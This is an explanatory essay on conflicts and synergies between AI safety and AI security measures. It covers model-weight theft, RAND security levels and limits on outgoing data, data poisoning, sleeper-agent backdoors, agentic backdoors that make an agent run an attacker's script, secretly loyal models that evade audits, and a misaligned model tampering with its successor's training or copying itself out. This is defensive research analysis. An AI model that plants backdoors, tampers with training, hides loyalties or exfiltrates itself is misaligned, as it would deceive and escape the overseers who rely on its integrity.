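# Conflicts and synergies between AI safety measures and AI security measures

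## What safety and security mean, and four ways their measures can relate

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm that an AI system causes to people or the world, whether or not an adversary is involved. AI security is the effort to protect an AI system, its data and its surroundings from adversaries who would steal, tamper with or disrupt them. The same measure often serves both goals. For example, a developer who keeps a dangerous model from being stolen protects both the company and the public. But the goals can also conflict. An outside expert who tests a model for dangerous behaviour needs access to it, and each person given access adds to the risk that the model is leaked or a password is stolen. Developers, evaluators and lawmakers all face such trade-offs, and to resolve one they need to know whether the two goals actually conflict or only appear to.

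A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, generates text by running input text through billions of numbers adjusted during training. These numbers, called the model weights, determine what the model does, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A safeguard is any measure that stops a deployed model from giving harmful help. For example, developers train models to refuse certain requests, set rules about who may hold an account, and add classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block some inputs or outputs. Safeguards serve safety, but adversaries can attack them like any other part of the system, so they need security too.

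### Where the line runs

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, compare the two fields by what they protect, who or what threatens it, and what kind of problem results. Safety work aims to keep a system from harming the world, while security work protects the system from people who would exploit it. For example, it is a safety failure when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and a security failure when someone slips false examples into a model's training data, even if the model has not yet hurt anyone.

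The two fields also focus on different threats. Security specialists assume a deliberate adversary, while safety specialists have mostly worried about accidents caused by, for example, a badly specified objective or a situation unlike anything in the training data. Qi and colleagues add that this contrast is fading, because an attack can cause the harms that safety specialists want to prevent.

The form of the problem follows from the threat, and here a little notation helps. Let L(m, x) be the loss when model m meets input x. If only accidents matter, x comes from the distribution D of ordinary use, and the designer wants the lowest average loss:

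minimise over m: the expected value of L(m, x), with x drawn from D

An adversary does not draw x from D but picks it. The designer then faces a game against the worst input in the set A that the adversary can reach:

minimise over m: the maximum of L(m, x) over all x in A

Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model fail. Ten million ordinary prompts will produce about ten failures, which may be tolerable. But an attacker who has found such a prompt can send it repeatedly, and the model will fail every time.

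Safety and security need different evidence because past accidents are a decent guide to future ones, whereas attackers change their methods when a defence appears. Security researchers tend to dismiss a defence after a single successful attack, but Qi and colleagues think it is a mistake to judge safety measures that way. For example, a watermark, which is a hidden statistical mark in machine-written text, is weak security because an attacker can remove it by rewording the text, but it still helps people recognise text that nobody has tried to disguise. Sometimes a designer cannot have both safety and security, since hardening a model against the worst inputs often makes it less accurate on ordinary ones.

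Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent alone, with safety concerning unintended harm and security concerning deliberate attack. Their analogy is a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental garbling, but an attacker can change the message and compute a new checksum. Detecting deliberate changes requires a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

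The analogy is good, but the definition is awkward when an attack causes injury. Lin and colleagues themselves describe a hijacked car that crashes as a security breach leading to a safety failure, although the hijacker may have intended the crash. Defining safety by the harm, whatever its cause, avoids this problem and lets one event count as a failure of both safety and security. This matters because assessing trade-offs requires knowing how a measure affects each goal.

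Not everyone distinguishes "safety" from "security". Lin and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts malicious use under "safety". By contrast, a "safe learning" programme of the US National Science Foundation explicitly excluded research on defence against adversaries. German and Spanish use one word for both ideas. Within engineering, *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) found inconsistent meanings of the two terms across power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications.

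The confusion arose because safety and security developed as separate communities with their own standards. Bhosale (2026) writes that risk management in industry still treats them separately. As an example of the consequences, Qi and colleagues recall that in 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure medical device makers considered cybersecurity, even though a safety framework was already in place.

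### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists divide their goal into three properties. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and attackers can recover large chunks of it word for word, even from commercial chatbots. Integrity means nobody alters data or systems without permission. In data poisoning, an adversary plants a few training examples that make the finished model misbehave, sometimes only when a particular trigger appears (a backdoor). Availability means the service stays usable. An adversary can flood a model with dummy requests until it has no capacity left for real users.

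The order of importance of security properties such as availability and confidentiality depends on the system. In a thesis on industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and pipelines, Kriaa (2016) ranks availability first and confidentiality last, reasoning that a data leak should not physically endanger anyone. This ranking does not carry over to AI, because the leaked data may be the model weights, and a thief who has those can run the model without the safeguards around it.

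### Two cases that strain the definitions

A jailbreak is an input crafted to get a model past its safeguards. Suppose one gets a model to explain how to build a bomb, but the explanation is naive and would never work. Critics quoted by Qi and colleagues in 2024 concluded that such attacks posed no practical hazard. In terms of safety, they had a point for the models of the time. A security specialist would reply that the safeguard was bypassed, which is a failure of integrity regardless of what the model wrote.

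Both judgements can be true. The harmless jailbreak proves that the safeguard can be bypassed, and the same kind of safeguard may later be used on a model that could give out dangerous information. So there is good reason to study the attack and repair the safeguard. There is less reason to rush out a repair that also turns away many legitimate users, since it would prevent little harm at present.

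The other case is the user who attacks a system for fun. Qi and colleagues place this in a grey area between accident and attack, and give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of casual users drawing bad behaviour out of a system. If intent separates safety from security, someone has to decide whether a prankster counts as an adversary. It is easier to classify the incident by what went wrong. If users got past a safeguard, its integrity failed, and if the output hurt somebody, that was a safety failure, whether or not anyone intended it. For planning purposes, it seems wiser to treat pranksters as adversaries, because they deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail, so averages over ordinary use no longer describe the inputs it will receive.

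### Four relations between measures

Engineers in other industries faced the question of how safety and security interact before AI developers did. *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (Pietre-Cambacedes and Bouissou, 2010) distinguishes four ways the two can relate, which Kriaa defines and illustrates. Doors can illustrate all four.

- Dependence: one goal cannot succeed unless the other does. Pilots can fly safely only if no intruder reaches the controls, so the passengers' safety depends on the security of the cockpit door. Kriaa's example is railway signalling, where an attacker who falsifies sensor data can disable the protection against accidents.
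- Reinforcement: a measure for one goal also advances the other. A steel door that holds back fire also holds back a burglar. In digital systems, a message authentication code can replace a checksum, because it catches accidental errors as well as deliberate changes.
- Conflict, or antagonism in the engineering literature: a measure for one goal makes the other worse. A fire exit must open for anyone who needs to get out. A vault must stay shut. A single door that has to do both jobs will fail at one of them.
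- Independence: a measure for one goal leaves the other as it was. A lit sign over the exit helps people to find it and does nothing to the lock.

Independence is worth looking for because, as Kriaa points out, people wrongly assume that a safety review will also have caught the security problems. Duplicated equipment is a typical example. A second identical computer takes over when the first breaks down, but if both run the same faulty software, an attacker who can get into one can get into the other.

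The four labels name the ways measures can relate but don't explain why they relate that way. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveyed fourteen formal methods, several of them built on tree diagrams of failures and attacks, and concluded that exactly how safety and security interact was still poorly understood. One measure can also fit several labels at once, as the cockpit door does.

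### The cockpit door of flight 9525

Airlines fortified their cockpit doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. On 24 March 2015, one of these doors kept the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 out of the cockpit. According to the *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) by BEA, the French accident investigator, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet within half a minute of the captain leaving. The entry buzzer sounded about four minutes after the captain left, and someone later knocked for three and a half minutes, but the co-pilot kept the door locked. All 150 people on board died. BEA's summary, *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, states that security requirements had produced a door that made entry impossible.

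The lock's designers had considered that pilots might need rescue. According to the final report, quoted in Code7700's *Case Study Germanwings 4U9525*, a crew member outside could enter an emergency code on a keypad, which sounded a signal in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody inside responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. Anyone inside could cancel the request by moving a switch to "lock".

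This works well for accidents, because an unconscious pilot will not touch the switch and the crew can get in, while a conscious pilot can still keep a hijacker out. But a pilot can use the same switch to shut out the captain, and the system cannot distinguish the two cases. Either the people outside or the person inside must have final control of the door. If the people outside have it, a hijacker can force the cabin crew to reveal the code, a danger that critics of keypads have raised, as Euronews (2015) reported. If the person inside has it, nobody can overrule a murderous pilot. Spending more on the door would not help, since a stronger door is also harder for the captain to get through.

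Some airlines required a member of the cabin crew to enter the cockpit whenever one pilot left it. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, did not. The rule reduces the danger by putting a second person within reach of the switch, but does not remove it, because the remaining pilot might overpower that person. The investigators accepted that the door had contributed to the crash, but they judged attacks from outside to be the greater threat, as FlightGlobal reported, and recommended no change to cockpit doors. One can dispute their estimate of the two risks, but they were right to compare them, because no available design removed both.

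### Telling a true conflict from its lookalikes

A conflict is real when a measure for one goal makes the other worse and more money alone would not remove the effect. The damage would remain even if the measure were built as well as anyone knows how and there were enough staff for both goals.

Competition for resources fails the test. A developer with ten free engineers may have to choose between testing a model for dangerous behaviour and hardening the servers that hold it. This is a real budgeting problem, but neither task harms the other, and a developer with twenty engineers could do both.

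Bad construction is harder to spot. Kriaa repeats a story about a European luxury car that thieves stole unusually often. The doors unlocked if the car rolled over, so that people could escape, but the car detected a roll-over by the weight on its roof, so thieves unlocked it by jumping on the roof. Kriaa classifies this as antagonism, but most of the problem came from the sensor, and a detector that also checked whether the car was upside down would have prevented the trick. A small real conflict would remain, because any car that unlocks after a crash gives thieves a reason to fake one.

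Formal definitions can miss this difference. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) gives each state of a system a safety score, which is the number of listed safe conditions it meets minus the number of listed unsafe ones, and a security score calculated the same way. A change has "conflicting effects" if one score rises and the other falls. In the paper's hypothetical pipeline, a security patch accidentally blocks the backup mechanism that should shut off the pump and the valve. This can count as a conflict under the definition, which is useful for flagging such problems, but a better patch would fix the problem without reducing security.

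Even the classic example of the locked door is only partly a conflict by this test. A push bar lets people out in a fire and keeps burglars from walking in. The conflict remains when the door must also stop something from leaving, because a thief who is already inside can use the bar too.

Commercial secrecy can also look like a conflict between safety and security. Many companies keep a chatbot's system prompt secret. This is the set of standing instructions the chatbot receives before the user's text. Qi and colleagues note that the reasons vary, since the prompt may be valuable intellectual property or may contain private data. If publishing it would only help a rival copy the product, the conflict is between the public's interest in seeing the prompt and the company's profit, and security is not at stake. If publishing it would expose private records or show an attacker how to get past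 a safeguard, there is a real security risk. The test is what the information would allow an adversary to do that they could not do before. Many documents contain both kinds of secret, so the answer may differ from one passage to the next.

Whether safety and security measures conflict can depend on what people know at the time. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram went down for about six hours. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (Arnaboldi and Aspinall, 2022) reconstructs how a faulty update passed an automatic check and an internal procedure then disconnected from the internet the servers that tell other computers where to find Facebook. A security response had disabled remote access, so engineers had to go to the machines in person. Cutting remote access is right if there is an intruder but wrong if a colleague has made a mistake, and someone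 may have to decide before anyone knows which it is. Until they know, the conflict is a true one. A faster way to tell a fault from an attack would remove much of it, so a true conflict today may later become an engineering problem.

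## Why the theft of model weights is also a safety failure

Safety depends on security most directly where the model weights are concerned, because a thief who copies them escapes most of the safeguards. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Most safeguards act only while the developer runs the model.
2. A thief runs the model alone, on other machines.
3. The main safeguard inside the weights, the trained refusal, costs little to remove.
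4. Nobody can take back a stolen copy.

If all four hold, theft cancels the safeguards for good.

### What a thief leaves behind

Most leading developers keep their best models closed. Customers send text over the internet, and the model runs only on infrastructure that the provider controls, as Rescorla explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). This lets the developer put a classifier between the user and the model or close the account of someone who misuses it. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, give an idea of what happens then. Their developers don't know how people use them, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

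Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, drew on interviews with about thirty experts. It concluded that someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The report put the running cost at under $0.005 per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process, so $5 bought at least 750,000 words. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The most capable models still need specialised hardware, so a thief could not run one on a laptop, but a criminal gang that can rent servers probably could run one.

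### Why refusals are shallow

A thief who takes a model's weights also gets its refusals, because the developer trains them into the weights. But the refusals are shallow because the model learns them after it has acquired its knowledge. In pre-training, it absorbs an enormous amount of text, including much of what people have written down about the world. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a far smaller set of examples that teach it to turn down certain requests. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to a question about poisons but leaves its knowledge of the chemistry intact. Anyone who holds the weights can keep adjusting them, and Rescorla notes that this costs little compared with the original training.

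*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that this once required a senior data scientist and can now be done on a laptop costing about $400. In May 2026 Hugging Face, a site where people share models, listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Many of these are probably versions of the same few originals, but the count excludes models altered in other ways.

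These figures show that refusals are easy to remove. They are less informative about how dangerous the answers are, since an altered model's answers can be as wrong as the bomb recipe that would never work. But the tested models were weaker than the best closed ones, so a thief with a stolen frontier model could expect better answers.

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model hard to alter even for someone who holds its weights, but it has not yet protected the big open releases. The maker of a program that removes safeguards told the Financial Times that he had stripped them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times. Leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data looks more promising, because nobody can unlock knowledge that a model never had, but a thief can still train the model on the missing documents. The approach also hardly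 works for hacking, since a model that can find software flaws to repair can also find them to exploit.

A thief who steals model weights may not need to remove any safeguards, because some internal models lack them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) lists the models that developers keep for internal use, including "helpful-only" versions without trained safeguards, which staff use in safety tests, and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Safety research therefore creates some of the files most worth stealing. This is a real but limited conflict, because the tests need such models and each one adds to what a thief can take. The article proposes keeping these models but guarding them more heavily than the public ones, at least well enough to defeat the standard operations of leading state hackers. That seems right, because few people need these versions and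 no customers are waiting for them.

### Why nobody can undo the theft

Stolen weights keep working whatever the developer does next. By contrast, a developer can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or adjusting a classifier, and a company can change a stolen password. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Its examples are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A stolen copy falls behind newer models but keeps its capabilities, so if it could help someone make a pathogen when it was stolen, it still can five years later.

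Safety depends on security for models that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, because their safeguards protect only against people who cannot get the weights. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security firm Pattern Labs, put this too broadly when he said in a talk with Nevo (2025), *The AI Security Landscape*, that "you can't be safe if you're not secure." Theft does not change the copy that the developer still runs, so the developer's own customers face no more accidents than before. If the model has no dangerous abilities, the theft is only a commercial loss.

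### RAND's five security levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND sorted attackers by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
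| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Limits on outgoing data that hardware enforces |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for storing the weights |

The requirements rise steeply from one security level to the next because a thief needs only one way in. RAND lists 38 ways to get at the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into, however good the passwords are. RAND therefore recommends independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Its experts agreed about the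 lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but that has partly changed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for a system that could plausibly withstand attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that builders could already use proven technology to make SL5 data centres for running trained models. But such a centre has limited connections and fixed software, and few people may enter it. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which excludes a chatbot with millions of users. Fixed software would presumably also make a faulty safeguard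 slower to repair, so this security measure may reduce safety in that respect.

Outsiders mostly have to guess which security level developers have reached. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated assessment, put most of them at SL2 to SL3 and estimated that SL5 could take five years. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates them as broadly equivalent to SL3 in 2026, with a few measures closer to SL4, although the break-ins and leaks it lists suggest that even SL3 is too high. Published policies give a clearer picture of what developers intend. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do, but AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows developers' commitments, found no details that would make the plans credible.

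If SL3 is the right estimate, the best models are protected against criminals but not against states. A developer that falls short of SL3 has little excuse, because RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that an organisation could put in place step by step within six to twelve months.

### Limits on outgoing data

One defence takes advantage of the sheer size of the weights. The time needed to copy them out is

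time = size of the weights / rate at which data can leave

If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief who has broken in needs about 33 minutes to copy them out at one gigabyte per second. If the developer caps outgoing data at one megabyte per second, the thief needs 23 days, and the security team has that long to notice. The cap still allows well over 100,000 words of text per second.

The same cap slows a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's computers, because the model would have to send as much data as a human thief would. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats such a model as an insider threat.

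This is reinforcement, but it reduces availability. A popular service sends out far more than one megabyte per second, and a cap high enough to serve all its customers may also be high enough for a patient thief. RAND reports that its experts debated output limits heatedly. Some called them incredibly useful and saw no great harm to legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to it. Both sides may be right about different machines, since a cluster that only trains models has few customers to serve and can operate under a low cap. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes controls of this kind, though the network enforces them and SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

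### Brundage's case for putting security first

If safeguards depend on secure weights, perhaps security should get money and attention first. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, gives three reasons for this order in *Why Security Comes First*, written shortly before Donald Trump's second term.

His timing argument is that security takes longer than safety research. On the estimates he cites, developers were years away from being able to resist well-resourced attacks by countries such as China and Russia. Chips, data centres and security clearances take more time than the gap between two generations of models. Safety research is mostly software and ideas, so AI can speed it up. A reasonably safe model can help make the next one safer.

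He also thinks security comes first conceptually, because nobody can govern a technology that cannot be contained, or keep a model controllable while strangers tamper with it. Even a society that wants to share some models widely needs to be able to withhold others.

The last reason is that developers have weak incentives to prevent theft. The developer pays for security, while the public bears much of the harm from a theft. The developer can also escape blame, because it may never discover the theft or may keep quiet about it. And a company that tightens security alone may fall behind its rivals. Brundage admits that companies have incentives to cut corners on safety too, but he thinks the problem is worse for security.

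The incentive argument is the strongest. It explains why developers that warn of theft still underinvest in security, and it suggests a remedy of imposing security requirements on all developers at once. RAND has since studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, with AI developers in mind. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level.

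The timing argument has weakened, because RAND now thinks that SL3 takes months and that builders could start on small SL5 centres today. The argument also has a gap, since a model can help with safety research only "if safe-ish", and somebody has to make it so. But attackers have also become faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

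The dispute is partly about definitions. Brundage defines safety as the absence of accidents, which excludes misuse of a stolen model. If safety means preventing harm whatever the cause, guarding the weights of a dangerous model is safety work. The remaining question is about budgets, and Brundage himself says that developers should work on safety and security at the same time.

### Open models, distillation and careful thieves

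The most damaging objection is that the same abilities become widely available even without theft. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and most Chinese developers let anyone download their models. Rescorla puts the historical lag at six months to a year. On these figures, perfect security at American developers would keep an ability from criminals for perhaps a year.

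That year can still be valuable. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, and software makers would want to repair them before criminals have a similar model. The lag is also an average over many tests, and it could grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. Developers who release weights on purpose can first check what the model can do, and they have reasons, such as independent research, that do not apply to theft. But the objection does show that weight security provides a delay, and the value of that delay depends on how people use it.

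A rival can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of another company's model, which it can collect through the public service. Nevo recounts that OpenAI claimed in early 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. In July 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, senior US officials called the practice "stealing", though Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. Rivals can also learn the techniques behind AI progress, which a later RAND report describes as far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, conversations and people's heads.

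Distillation weakens the case for guarding only the weights, but it is a poor substitute for stealing them. Someone who distills a model has to pay for training and gets only an imitation. The original developer's safeguards also stay active, so the copyist sees few answers that the classifiers would block. The copy will still learn general programming skill, which may be enough for some kinds of hacking.

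A thief may apply its own safeguards, so the theft of a model does not always make it available to everyone. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it from terrorists and dissidents, and a rival company must consider its customers. But the thief decides which uses to forbid, and a state that steals a model for cyberattacks will not forbid those. The original developer cannot inspect or repair the thief's safeguards. The theft also creates a second copy to guard, and a criminal gang that could never break into the developer's servers may find the thief's easier to break into.

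## Keeping training data, code and checkpoints untampered

Unlike theft, tampering changes the copy of a model that the developer runs, so the model can harm the developer's customers while every safeguard seems to be working. The risk begins long before the weights are finished, because a model gets its behaviour from training data rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote and a colleague can check. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that developers neglect this side of security. Companies prevent outages because outages lose them money, and RAND has published a framework for preventing theft, but nothing equivalent exists for tampering.

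### Who can tamper, and where

Developers collect text, mostly from the public web, and filter out what they don't want. They pre-train a model on the rest and then fine-tune it. Fine-tuning often uses a reward model, which is a separate model that scores answers, or a grader, which is a program that checks the result of a task. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment, and one of these becomes the product.

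| Stage | Who could tamper | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Anyone who can post on the web, companies that sell data | A trigger phrase switches off the model's refusals |
| Filtering | Staff or intruders who can change the filter | Poison gets through that the filter used to catch |
| Pre-training | Staff or intruders who can change the code or add data | A backdoor enters without passing any filter |
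| Fine-tuning | Staff, contractors, users whose ratings become training data | The model secretly favours a person or a state |
| Reward models and graders | Staff, contractors who rate answers | Harmful answers score well, so training reinforces them |
| Stored checkpoints | Anyone who can write to the storage | A poisoned model replaces the one that passed the tests |

Outsiders can poison training data without breaking into anything, by putting malicious text on the public web. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put such text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get past the model's safeguards in 2025. Outsiders cannot choose which texts survive the developer's filter, but an insider can read the filter's code and write malicious text designed to pass it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers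 vet fine-tuning data less carefully because most of it comes from private sources.

AI agents are also possible insiders. Developers already use models to write code, and a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor. A rule that nobody may change training data on their own would stop both such a model and a human spy.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Data poisoning works because a model learns whatever patterns its training data contains. An attacker can write documents in which a rare string of characters always comes before an unwanted behaviour, and the model learns the connection. The string almost never occurs in ordinary text, so ordinary tests don't trigger the behaviour.

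Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The main runs used 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a training budget. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models in all, with three repetitions of every set-up.

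A hundred documents were too few. With 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model the arithmetic is:

poisoned tokens = 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000

all training tokens = 13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion

share = 420,000 / 260 billion = about 0.00016%

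That is one token in roughly 620,000. If a filter caught 99% of the poisoned documents, an attacker would need to plant 25,000 of them instead of 250, which is still very few on the scale of the web.

The trigger made the model write useless text, but did not make it reveal anything dangerous or take any action. Without the trigger, the model wrote normally. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker would need to tamper with the fine-tuning data to do this. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives safety training, and nobody seems to have published a replication on a model larger than 13 billion parameters.

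### Whether safety training removes the poison

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) gave early evidence that safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), Hubinger's team trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation but harmfully in another context, such as when the prompt gave a different year. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it, could even hide that behaviour. But Hubinger's team did not plant the backdoors during pre-training, so the result is stronger evidence about tampering by insiders than about outsiders who post poisoned data on the web.

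Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data, including some safety data, to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an attacker need not plant because it would occur naturally on some machines. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script. The largest model issued the command to do this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued it, and their scores on standard tests matched those of clean models.

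The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix that mentioned the rule in passing. Poison written as sample conversations reached only 3.2% in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on clean data easily overwrites a habit of responding but not a belief about what a situation calls for. Poison written as prose is also harder to filter out, because a dull technical note is harder to spot than a strange conversation.

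The dangerous backdoor needed many more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run. The results therefore don't show that 250 web pages can plant a dangerous backdoor in any coding agent.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. Attacks grew stronger with size in Hu's experiments, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite after fine-tuning. Their poison made models prefer one company to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters and under 15% in one with 1.3 billion. One possible reason is that a general preference affects many ordinary answers, which fine-tuning can correct, whereas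 a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. Neither team could afford to train a model close in size to frontier models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

### Looking for a backdoor afterwards

Detection has improved since *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that works without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. It flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of them about 5% of the time. The scanner did less well on six models that had learned to write insecure code, where the output varies. It found a working trigger in most of them, but not all.

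Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Lamerton and Roger caution that nobody knows whether probes would work on a model trained to evade them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which finds text that resembles a backdoor's trigger but doesn't activate the backdoor. For a backdoor triggered by a deployment label, it produced phrases like "you are now deployed". These phrases would give an investigator a good clue, but the investigator would still have to find the trigger and what it does.

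### Traits and loyalties in data that looks clean

A filter can remove only what it can detect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, sometimes developed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in some small open models.

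If a fondness for cats can spread this way, a harmful trait might too, even without an attacker. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the effect requires both models to come from the same base model, so the riskiest data is text that a developer's model wrote for its own further training. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, developers who adjust all the weights may face less risk.

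Insiders could deliberately plant a secret loyalty in a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The paper mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions, though this behavior can arise without anyone planting it.

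Lamerton and Roger deliberately trained a loyalty to a certain politician into Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to encourage extreme acts, including violence, when a user's views suggested that the act would benefit that politician. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger the behaviour, and in at most one of 100 where somebody else would benefit. Auditors who could only converse with the models tried five techniques and detected nothing, even when they knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Once they knew the politician's name, their best technique succeeded 17% of the time. Inspecting the training data worked better. Another language model, asked to rate samples of the data for concern, picked out poisoned examples, although it became less precise as the poisoned share fell from 12.5% to about 3%. The poisoned share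 in Souly's largest model was about 20,000 times smaller than that 3%.

An insider who poisons a model to make it disloyal can also poison the monitor meant to catch it. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, researchers needed only 32 poisoned examples to put a backdoor in a safety classifier. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes how an insider with a password that removes a model's safeguards could use that model to slip unrecorded data into the training of the next one.

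### What a safety evaluation takes for granted

A safety evaluation describes a product only if the developer ships the same weights that the evaluator tested. If a model refuses all of an evaluator's thousand dangerous requests, but someone then swaps the checkpoint or an employee uploads the wrong file, the result no longer shows how the shipped model will behave.

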